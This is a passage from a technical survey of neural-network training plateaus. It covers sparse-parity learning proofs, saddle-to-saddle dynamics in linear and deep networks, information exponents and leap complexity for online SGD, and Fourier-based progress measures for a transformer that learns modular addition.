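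Later work has relaxed some of the conditions, though never all at once. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that, for two relevant bits, standard minibatch SGD succeeds with about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, while training both layers of a ReLU network together. In the first phase of training, the network's weights are small and many units train largely independently. Only a small fraction of them need to pick out the relevant bits, because the input and output weights of those units grow together until the units dominate the network. In the second phase, SGD maintains and balances the features they have learned. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the analysis of two-bit parity to inputs that also contain an easier but misleading feature, and proves that online minibatch SGD learns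 that feature first.

For larger k, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* cuts the number of examples from about n^(k+1), its estimate for the theorem of Barak and colleagues, to about n^(k−1). The method uses only the signs of the gradient entries and ignores entries below a threshold. The units raise their input to the k-th power, so the gate contains no products of more than k − 1 bits and the gradient on irrelevant bits is exactly zero on average. In half of the units, the relevant weights then stay at their starting values while weight decay shrinks the irrelevant ones geometrically. In the other half, all the weights shrink, so the relevant weights in the first half come to dominate the network.

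That proof still needs initial weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about n^(k−1) examples. With batches this large, every step has, with high probability, the same sign pattern as a step along the population gradient, so noise doesn't interfere. The paper contrasts this with a proof by Abbe and colleagues (2023) that works with single examples. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs instead of bits, which may make the problem substantially easier, and trains the two layers separately. The paper also lists a result by Suzuki and colleagues (2023) for a form of Langevin dynamics, in which training deliberately adds random noise. This method needs only about n examples, but the network's width and the number of steps both grow exponentially with n.

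| Proof | Relevant bits | Batch size | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, ReLU network | any even k | about n^k | first layer trains for one step only |
| Barak and colleagues, disjoint-PolyNet | any k, one per block | any | special architecture |
| Glasgow | 2 | about n | two relevant bits only |
| *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* | k up to about √n | about n^(k−1) | k-th-power units, sign updates |

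None of these proofs covers ordinary small-batch SGD on a ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights when there are more than two relevant bits. For that case, the evidence for gradual convergence comes from exact theory for similar cases, brute-force calculations of the gap, and measurements of the weights.

### Watching the weights move

To make the drift visible in an ordinary run, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. For a network with several units, they took the maximum over the whole first layer.

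As long as the gradient stays close to its starting value, each weight follows a biased random walk, and the Fourier gap makes the bias largest on the relevant bits. After enough steps the bias outweighs the noise, so the weight that has moved furthest should be a relevant one, and the measure should rise in a nearly straight line. Without a bias, the measure would follow the largest of many random walks and flatten out over time.

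In the example with 51 bits and batches of 128, the drift on one relevant weight equals the noise only after about 3,000 steps. But the measure uses only the weight that has moved most, and the farthest of 51 random walks typically ends about two and a half times as far from its start as a single walk does. The drift would therefore take nearly 20,000 steps to dominate the measure if the gradient didn't grow in the meantime.

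A rising curve of weight movement means little on its own, because weights move even when there is nothing to learn. Barak and colleagues therefore also trained on pure noise, with no parity to find. The loss was flat in both cases, but during the plateau in the parity runs, the weight movement was clearly distinguishable from the maximum of unbiased random walks. An unbiased walk would have produced the same curve as the control, so this difference is evidence of a bias that the timing of the runs could not provide.

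Barak and colleagues made the comparison visually and did not try to model how the measure evolves. The measure also shows how far the weights have moved, but not whether they moved toward the relevant bits. Checking that requires looking at the individual weights, and it is possible here only because the experimenter knows which bits are relevant. They also acknowledge that their definition of a progress measure is weak. Any algorithm that isn't memoryless has such a measure. For a program that works through a fixed list of subsets, it can simply be the program's position in the list.

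### Where the signal vanishes

Under the gradual account, training depends on a detectable gradient, so it should fail where the gradient is too small. The formula for majority shows how quickly the gradient shrinks as the number of relevant bits grows. For a 51-bit input, the next table gives the number of examples needed to reduce the noise in one entry of the gradient to the size of the signal.

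| Relevant bits k | Gradient on a relevant bit | Examples for noise to equal signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 93 million |
| 8 | 0.000008 | 7.6 billion |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 290 billion |

At k = 26, about half of the bits, the gradient is around 0.000000002 on both relevant and irrelevant bits, so there is no gap between them.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested dense parities of this kind. They chose the relevant set at random from all subsets of the input bits, so about half of the bits usually mattered. Their network had a single hidden layer of ReLU units, with ten times as many units as input bits, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the input grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than random guessing in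 any reasonable time.

They explained the failure with a theorem that holds for any architecture. Fix the weights, and ask how much the population gradient changes when a different parity supplies the labels. The variance of the gradient across a set of candidate parities is at most

G² / (number of candidates),

where G² bounds the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its weights. The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated, so a network's slopes can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. With 30 bits and all subsets allowed, there are about a billion candidates, and the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically no more than 1/33,000 of G. Each additional bit halves the bound on the variance.

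The same theorem applies to sparse parities but does not rule out learning them. With 4 relevant bits out of 51, there are 249,900 candidates, so the theorem allows a signal of up to one five-hundredth of G. The two papers therefore do not conflict. The number of candidates grows as a fixed power of n when k is fixed and exponentially when it is not, and the largest signal the theorem allows shrinks accordingly.

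Researchers disagree about how much the theorem proves about training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that failure follows formally if the learner receives each gradient with a small arbitrary error, far below the precision of a computer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) objects that a gradient which hardly depends on the answer is strong evidence, but not proof, that SGD fails. The right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. This objection concerns specially designed procedures and gives no reason to think a standard network would succeed.

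*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that even when a landscape has no traps and a downhill path exists, the gradient may give no usable direction for finding it. For the parity of all n bits in a tree-shaped network, the paper proves that a descending path leads away from the starting point. But any such path has order at least n/2, which means that the loss falls only in proportion to the distance moved raised to the power n/2 or higher. With 100 bits, moving a tenth of a unit would lower the loss by roughly 10^(−50).

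The 2017 experiment doesn't by itself favour either account of plateaus, since a random search through a billion subsets would fail too. Parities that involve almost all of the bits make a better test. If every bit but one is relevant, there are only n candidate subsets, and a search over them would finish almost at once. The gradient, however, depends heavily on the starting weights. When all weights are +1 or −1, the coefficients of majority are symmetrical, shrinking toward the middle orders and then growing again. With 51 bits, the coefficient for the product of all the bits is therefore as large as that for a single bit, but this symmetry disappears when the weights are unequal.

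Whether training succeeds depends on the gradient, not on the number of candidate subsets. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns almost-full parities perfectly from random weights of +1 or −1, whereas gradient descent with limited precision and correlation loss cannot learn them from Gaussian weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had attributed the difficulty of learning parities to the random choice of the relevant bits, and noted that a suitable network can learn the full parity when it is known in advance. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that with Gaussian starting weights, even one fixed parity takes a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits, although a search over subsets would have only one to try. This happens because majority functions with such weights have almost no correlation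 with the parity.

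## Do plateaus in other problems work the same way, and what does noise do there?

The idealised parity network learned slowly at first because each relevant weight grew at a rate set by the others, and all of them started small. Many other networks share this property. Their training starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, and the plateau is the time the weights take to leave it. Most theories of these plateaus leave out the noise from random batches. In theories that include it, the noise in a single step can be thousands of times larger than the drift. This is the strongest theoretical case for a stage of training that resembles a search.

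### One component of a linear network

The simplest example comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies networks without activation functions. These networks multiply the input by one table of weights and then by another. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss still plateaus and drops suddenly during training because the weights multiply each other.

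The data in their analysis consist of several components, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. The network represents a component of correct strength s with one weight in each layer, w₁ and w₂, and the strength it has learned so far is a = w₁w₂. The loss is ½(s − a)². The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes. That point is a saddle, because raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

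If the two weights start out equal, gradient flow gives

a′ = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward a limit. As long as a is small, the factor s − a hardly changes and a grows exponentially. The time to grow from a₀ to a is

t = (1/2s) × ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))].

If the component starts at 0.001 and its target is 1, it reaches half strength after 3.45 units of time. The table shows what happens up to that point.

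| Share of the time to half strength | Strength a | Fall in loss since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0056 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| 57% | 0.05 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.15 | 28% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 150% | 0.97 | 99.9% |

In the first 57 per cent of the time a takes to reach half strength, it grows fiftyfold while the loss falls by only about 10 per cent. The logarithm of a would follow a nearly straight line during this period, so anyone who could measure a could forecast the end of the plateau well in advance.

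The starting value has only a weak effect on the wait: starting at one millionth instead of one thousandth doubles it. Saxe and colleagues started at one millionth in a simulation with 32 items, related by a five-level family tree, and 1,000 features per item. Linear networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, even though such weights don't satisfy its assumptions exactly. A network with a tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped curve) behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

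In these linear networks, every point with zero gradient is either a saddle or a global minimum, so there is always a path to lower loss from a plateau above the global minimum.

### From one saddle to the next

Components with larger s grow faster, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. Suppose the data contain two components, of strengths 1 and 0.5, and the network starts with both at a strength of one millionth. The stronger component reaches half its final strength after 6.9 units of time and the weaker one after 13.1. In between, the loss pauses near 20 per cent of its initial value. By then the network has left the saddle where it represents neither component and is close to another, where it represents only the stronger one.

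Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes each plateau as the best approximation to the target that the network can make with a given number of components. If the weights start at a size of order ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops, so the steps in the loss curve look sharper. During each plateau, the network's output appears constant while the next component grows.

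The staircase also depends on the training rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser that gives every direction in an update the same strength. In a two-layer linear network, according to results the paper credits to Vasudeva and colleagues, the spectral method learns all components at the same speed and doesn't pass through the saddles. It also no longer learns from simple to complex, because it finishes learning the weakest components first. Both methods have the same target, so at least in this setting a plateau doesn't show that the solution was hard to find.

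### Beyond linear networks

Linear networks are very different from the networks people use, and much of the recent theory tries to close the gap. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a common framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution "simple" if a few hidden units can express it, where a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. In a linear network, a simple solution is one with low rank.

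*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) works out what the units in a two-layer network do during a plateau. At the start, all units are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant unit has a utility, which is the average product of its output and the error that the rest of the network still makes. Training then repeats two stages.

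1. The dormant units turn toward directions of higher utility and slowly grow. They turn faster than they grow, so they can line up with a useful feature while still contributing almost nothing. The loss stays flat.
2. Once a unit is large enough to matter, it becomes active. The active units adjust together and the loss drops. This leaves a new error, which gives the remaining dormant units new utilities.

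The theory also predicts which unit becomes active first. A unit activates when its utility, summed over time, reaches a threshold that depends on the unit's initial size. In the simplest case, with a starting size of 0.001, the threshold is about 7. If the unit's output depends on the product of three small weights instead of two, the threshold is 999. The random starting weights affect which unit activates first, but no randomness enters after the start.

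Kunin and colleagues trained a network with 18 hidden units on addition modulo 20. They used all 400 pairs of numbers, so the network could not memorise the training pairs and fail on unseen ones. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order from strongest to weakest, with a plateau before each. The estimated minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight times as long, other things being equal.

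For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, they prove that their two-stage description matches gradient flow. For the other cases they rely on conjectures, simplifying assumptions and simulations. They point out that real loss curves often have no visible steps. The theory may cover only special conditions, or a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, and the theory can't be used to tell which is true.

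Depth makes the first plateau much more sensitive to the size of the starting weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with smooth activations whose first r layers start with weights of size ε, while the other layers start at ordinary size. The total number of layers changes the time to escape the plateau only by a constant factor, but r affects how quickly that time grows as ε shrinks. The reason is easiest to see in a chain with one weight per layer, where each small weight w grows at a rate proportional to w^(r − 1) because its gradient contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights. The table below gives the time for the weights to reach 0.1, in units set by the strength of the signal.

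| Small layers r | Starting from 0.001 | Starting from 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same growth laws hold for full networks. In their simulations, they fitted one constant for each r at the smallest starting scale, and the theory then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

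This result complicates the view that networks learn features one at a time. As a network with a single output leaves the first saddle, it learns the target's features together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the inputs. The theorem also requires the label to correlate linearly with the inputs, which excludes parities of two or more bits.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the best direction of escape from the first saddle is close to low rank in the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the strongest component is at least twice as large as any other. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves saddle-to-saddle training for ReLU networks, but only when the training inputs are at right angles to one another. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model and shows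 that two of the weight matrices line up along a single pattern during the first stage, while the matrices that produce the attention scores stay close to their tiny starting values. A progress measure based on attention scores would therefore miss this progress.

For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing saddle-to-saddle behaviour throughout training as an open problem. Rawal and DeWeese's theorem covers deep nonlinear networks, but only through the first escape from a saddle. The slow-departure account is therefore well supported for small starting weights and simple architectures, but much less so for the later plateaus of a large network.

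### When noise is larger than the drift

Nearly all of this theory uses gradient flow, so the weights cannot move randomly. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath studied the opposite extreme, where each step uses a single new example.

The learner estimates one unknown direction in N-dimensional space. In a typical version of the problem, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is a function f of the input's component along that direction. The learner is given f. The overlap m between its estimate and the true direction is about 1/√N at a random start and 1 when the estimate is correct. The average loss depends only on m.

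The information exponent, k, is the order of the first nonzero derivative of the average loss at m = 0. If k is 1, the loss slopes downhill there. If k is 3, the slope and curvature are both zero there, and for small m the loss falls only in proportion to m³. The drift is then proportional to m², so it is extremely weak at the start.

Small changes to f can change the exponent. The exponent is 2 for f(x) = x², but it is 1 for f(x) = x³ because x³ correlates with x. Subtracting 3x from x³ removes exactly the part that correlates with x, so x³ − 3x has an exponent of 3.

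Ben Arous and his co-authors prove how many examples online SGD needs and show that these counts are the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, within the range of step sizes they consider. The next table gives the counts for 10,000 dimensions, leaving out constants, and the size of the noise relative to the drift in the first step.

| Information exponent k | Examples needed | With N = 10,000 | Noise relative to drift at the start |
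|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 10,000 | about equal |
| 2 | N log N | 92,000 | 100 times |
| 3 | N² | 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 4 | N³ | 1 trillion | 1 million times |

Once the overlap is no longer tiny, the rest of training takes only about N examples, whatever the exponent. For exponents of 2 or more, training therefore uses almost all of its data to gain a first small overlap. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, training used 300,000 examples for the x² problem and 90 million for the x³ − 3x problem, nearly all of them in this stage. Runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 learned quickly on both problems and stayed close to the noise-free path.

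Noise lengthens the plateau indirectly, by forcing a smaller step size δ. Each step moves the overlap m by a drift of about (δ/N) × m^(k−1) plus a random amount of about δ/N. Over T steps, the random moves add up to about δ√T/N. If that total exceeds the initial overlap of 1/√N, it can erase that overlap, so δ must be small enough to keep the total below it. With k = 3 and N = 10,000 dimensions, noise-free training with a step size of 1 would take about 1 million steps. Noise forces the step size down to about 0.01, and the plateau then lasts about 100 million steps.

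That figure is the square of the 10,000-to-1 ratio of noise to drift, so the stage lasts about as long as it takes the drift to become distinguishable from the noise.

### Leap complexity

The information exponent applies to a target with one unknown direction. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced a counterpart called the leap for functions that depend on several unknown bits or directions.

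Any function of bits is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. To find the leap, arrange the products in an order and note how many new bits each one introduces. The largest such number is the cost of that order, and the leap is the lowest cost that any order achieves. For example, take

x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇.

In the order written, the products introduce one, two and four new bits. No other order has a smaller largest step, so the leap is 4. A parity of k bits is a single product, so its leap is k. With Gaussian inputs and one direction, x³ − 3x has a leap of 3, the same as its information exponent.

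Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap L takes about n^(L−1) steps of online SGD on n inputs, or about n steps if L is 1. The time depends on the leap because the gradient gives only a faint signal about a product whose bits are all unknown, as the parity calculation showed, but a stronger one once the network has learned some of the bits. Each plateau lasts until the network finds the next group of new bits.

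Adding a simpler term to the target can therefore greatly shorten training. With 100 inputs, learning a product of eight bits should take on the order of 100⁷ steps, or 100 trillion. If the target also contains the product of the first four of those bits, the leap falls to 4 and the estimate to 1 million steps. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits of the one before. The error fell in four stages, and they estimated the waits at roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps.

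The extra term would not speed up a search over complete sets of eight bits, which would still have 186 billion candidates to check. But a search in stages would also be faster, because it would have only 3.9 million ways to choose the first four bits and 3.3 million ways to choose the rest. The speed-up shows that training uses partial solutions, but it doesn't show how training finds each part.

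The formal proof of the conjecture covers only Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained with a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. It shows saddle-to-saddle behaviour only when the leaps grow during training. The general conjecture also allows for rare exceptions, in which particular coefficients make a function harder to learn than expected from its leap.

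Neither the leap nor the information exponent measures the difficulty of a problem for every method. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that, with a large enough learning rate, reusing batches or alternating updates between layers can require fewer examples than online SGD. Their updates depend on the label in ways that go beyond its correlation with the network's output. The search stage is therefore long partly because online SGD uses each example only once and relies on that correlation alone.

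### Search, drift or both?

When the information exponent is 3, a few thousand steps from the search stage of online SGD would look like a random walk. The paths also vary from run to run during this stage, but not after it. In noise-free training with the same exponent, the wait is inversely proportional to the initial overlap, so a start with half the overlap takes twice as long. In online SGD, the accumulated noise is about as large as the initial overlap, so even runs from the same start can finish at quite different times. Widely spread finishing times are therefore compatible with a drift when training uses one example at a time.

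Training is still not a random search, because the population gradient points toward the answer from any positive overlap. Random search alone would be hopeless, since in 10,000 dimensions the chance that a random direction has an overlap of even 0.5 with the right one is less than 1 in 10^600.

Ben Arous and colleagues also describe a case with noise and no drift. If the labels follow x² − 1 and the learner tries to fit them with a straight line, the average loss is the same in every direction, so the weights wander around the sphere and never gain a noticeable overlap. If the mismatch instead gives the drift the wrong sign, online SGD fails to find the direction in any number of steps that grows as a power of N. A search that relied on noise would have no reason to fail in these cases and succeed in the others, so the progress comes from drift, which noise hides for most of the stage.

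Noise may help the weights leave positions where the drift vanishes. When the exponent is odd and at least 3, a start with negative overlap drifts toward zero, where the drift vanishes, so something else has to move the weights to the positive side. The main theorems exclude this case by assuming a positive start, which happens half the time. Ben Arous and colleagues expect similar results for other starts if there is enough noise along the right direction. Without that noise, a learner that starts at exactly zero overlap can stay there forever.

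Noise can help in a similar way at ordinary saddles. Rawal and DeWeese cite work by Du and colleagues (2017) showing that gradient descent without noise can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddles, and other work showing that random disturbances speed up the escape when the loss curves downward in some direction. Near such a saddle, gradient descent makes any displacement along the downhill direction grow exponentially, so a random nudge can save the long time a smaller displacement would need to grow to the same size.

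## How is a progress measure built from a Fourier transform?

In sparse parity, the experimenter knows from the start which weights should grow, but this isn't known for most tasks. To get around this for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how a fully trained network adds, then measured how much of that method the network already contained at earlier points in training.

### The network and its training

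The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network is a one-layer transformer that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. An embedding table converts each symbol into 128 numbers. An attention layer with four parts, called heads, then combines information about the two inputs, and 512 ReLU units process the result. A final table converts the activity of these units into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The loss falls as the right answer's score rises relative to the others. If all the scores are equal, which is equivalent to pure guessing, the loss is ln 113, or about 4.73.

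Nanda and colleagues trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30 per cent) and tested on the others. Every step used all the training pairs, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) was a single step, and the weight updates had no batch noise.

The optimiser was AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that sets the step size for each weight separately and also applies weight decay. AdamW multiplies the weight decay, here 1, by the learning rate, here 0.001, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve about every 700 steps. The network fitted its training pairs early, but took around 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100 per cent test accuracy.

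### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers much as a clock adds hours. It places the numbers around a circle, so that a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The method has four steps.

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for several frequencies at once.
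2. The attention layer and the ReLU units add the angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the final table computes cos(w(a+b−c)) from these two values. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

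The second step requires multiplying two waves, and in this network attention does part of the multiplication. In two of the four heads, the share of attention on a rather than b is a wave in the two numbers, and it multiplies the waves from the embedding. The other two heads seem mainly to strengthen the embedding's signal.

A smaller example can be checked by hand. Modulo 7, the sum 3 + 5 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the last. The angle for 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the angle for 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.43 × 0.97 ≈ 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The next table shows the score of every possible answer.

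| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to the right one. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. The same cancellation works for any odd modulus. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general formula but cautions that a network need not implement it literally.

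The network of Nanda and colleagues uses only five of its 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost exactly a full turn. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves separates it from the right answer. If all five waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. A single wave would have to be around 1,500 times as strong as each of these five to give the same margin.

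### Evidence that the network adds this way

The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues fitted all of them with a weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)). This formula has only five adjustable weights, but it explained 95 per cent of the variance. When they replaced the network's scores with the fitted ones, the test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the 5 per cent that the formula left out had slightly worsened the network's predictions.

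The inner layers also fit the description. Only six frequencies have a non-negligible magnitude in the embedding, and the later layers use five of them. For 433 of the 512 ReLU units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance.

A good fit could still describe a by-product of the computation, so ablation, which means deleting parts of the computation, gives stronger evidence. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. Ten directions in the ReLU layer's output carry the key frequencies, and removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

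Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. In one network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, however, the waves explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the scores, although its test loss was below one millionth.

### From the algorithm to a measure

Once the algorithm is known, the same deletions can be applied to the network at any point in training. The recipe is as follows.

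1. Find the key frequencies of the finished network by taking a Fourier transform of its final table and keeping the frequencies with sizeable coefficients.
2. Take the network as it was at an earlier epoch and run it on all 12,769 pairs. For each possible answer c, the scores form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns.
3. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites each table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b, and either wave may be constant. Four patterns belong to each key frequency (cosine or sine of a, times cosine or sine of b), so five frequencies have 20.
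4. For the restricted loss, keep the parts of those 20 patterns that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), along with the constant, and set everything else to zero. Convert the result back into scores and compute the loss.
5. For the excluded loss, remove only the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs.

Two imaginary networks show why this separates memorisation from addition. The memoriser scores the right answer 20 on each training pair and everything else zero. The adder uses the five waves, each with a strength of 8. The table gives their approximate losses.

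| Network | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 0 | 4.73 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Adder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.73 |

Unlike the training loss, the restricted loss distinguishes the two. The memoriser's scores are isolated spikes, and a Fourier transform spreads each spike thinly over all 12,769 patterns, so very little of it falls on the key ones. The memoriser still does slightly better than guessing, because its stored answers are correct sums and contain a small component of every wave.

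The excluded loss must be computed on training pairs because a network that has only memorised those pairs fails on unseen ones with or without the key frequencies. On the training pairs, the excluded loss stays close to zero while the network relies on memorisation and rises when the network starts to depend on the key frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues added two simpler measures. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly a table's strength is distributed over the frequencies. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest have zero strength. The second is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which shows whether the network is reaching its training loss with smaller weights.

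The restricted and excluded losses, unlike the Gini coefficient, require the final key frequencies, which are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version of the excluded loss that doesn't need them, in which they deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss. The curves for the two versions looked broadly similar.

### Three phases of training

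When Nanda and colleagues plotted these measures over the main training run, they found three phases.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
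| Gini coefficient | fairly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls together with the training loss, so the network is fitting its data without the frequencies it will eventually use. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. During circuit formation, the training and test losses both stay flat for 8,000 epochs while the excluded loss rises. The network still gives the same answers to its training pairs but increasingly computes them by rotation. The sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase, and faster during cleanup.

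Fitting the five waves to the network's scores at each epoch also measures their strengths directly. These strengths grew smoothly. If training had found a general solution by random search, the waves should have stayed weak until shortly before the test loss dropped.

As in the parity experiments, there was a control, here a run without weight decay. The network memorised the training pairs but never generalised, and the excluded loss did not rise. The four runs from other starting weights went through the same three phases. All four finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

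The restricted loss gives a weaker early warning than the excluded loss. It starts to fall before the test loss does, but its curve bends when the test loss begins to drop, and it continues to fall during cleanup. The Gini coefficient moves mostly during cleanup, and it depends on how the network was trained. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, some networks reached over 99.95 per cent test accuracy with a Gini coefficient of only 0.20 to 0.26 in the embedding. Networks trained with weight decay mostly ended between 0.55 and 0.8.

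### Why the test loss stays high while the circuit forms

A network can contain a working method of addition and still fail on unseen pairs, because its output adds the scores from the adding circuit to those from memorisation. The imaginary memoriser gave unseen pairs a score of zero, but a real network computes its memorised answers with the same weights that process every other pair. On an unseen pair, these weights produce large, more or less arbitrary scores, which can outweigh the correct scores from the adding circuit.

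Suppose the circuit scores the right answer 8 points above all the others, while memorisation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to every score. There are 112 wrong answers, and the largest boost that noise gives any of them is typically about 10 points. The network would get only about 30 per cent of unseen pairs right. Halving the noise would raise this to about 90 per cent, and halving the noise again would raise it to nearly 100 per cent, although the circuit hasn't changed. Removing the noise by hand at the start would have given perfect accuracy.

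The restricted loss is computed after this kind of deletion. Nanda and colleagues also computed the accuracy of the restricted scores, which was higher than the network's actual accuracy during training. The network could therefore add before it had removed the noise that made its answers wrong.

The noise does no harm on the training pairs, where the memorised scores are correct, so the training loss stays low throughout the changeover. As the circuit becomes stronger, the memorised scores become redundant, and weight decay removes them because it favours whichever solution fits the data with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this removal speeds up as the circuit nears completion, which would explain why the test loss falls so abruptly. The three phases don't depend on this speculation, because they come from the measurements.

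### Beyond modular addition

A progress measure is of limited use if a new one has to be invented for each task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the method to a large family of tasks in which a network has to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the result can depend on the order.

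The extension replaces angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens if c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so a frequency is a special case of a representation.

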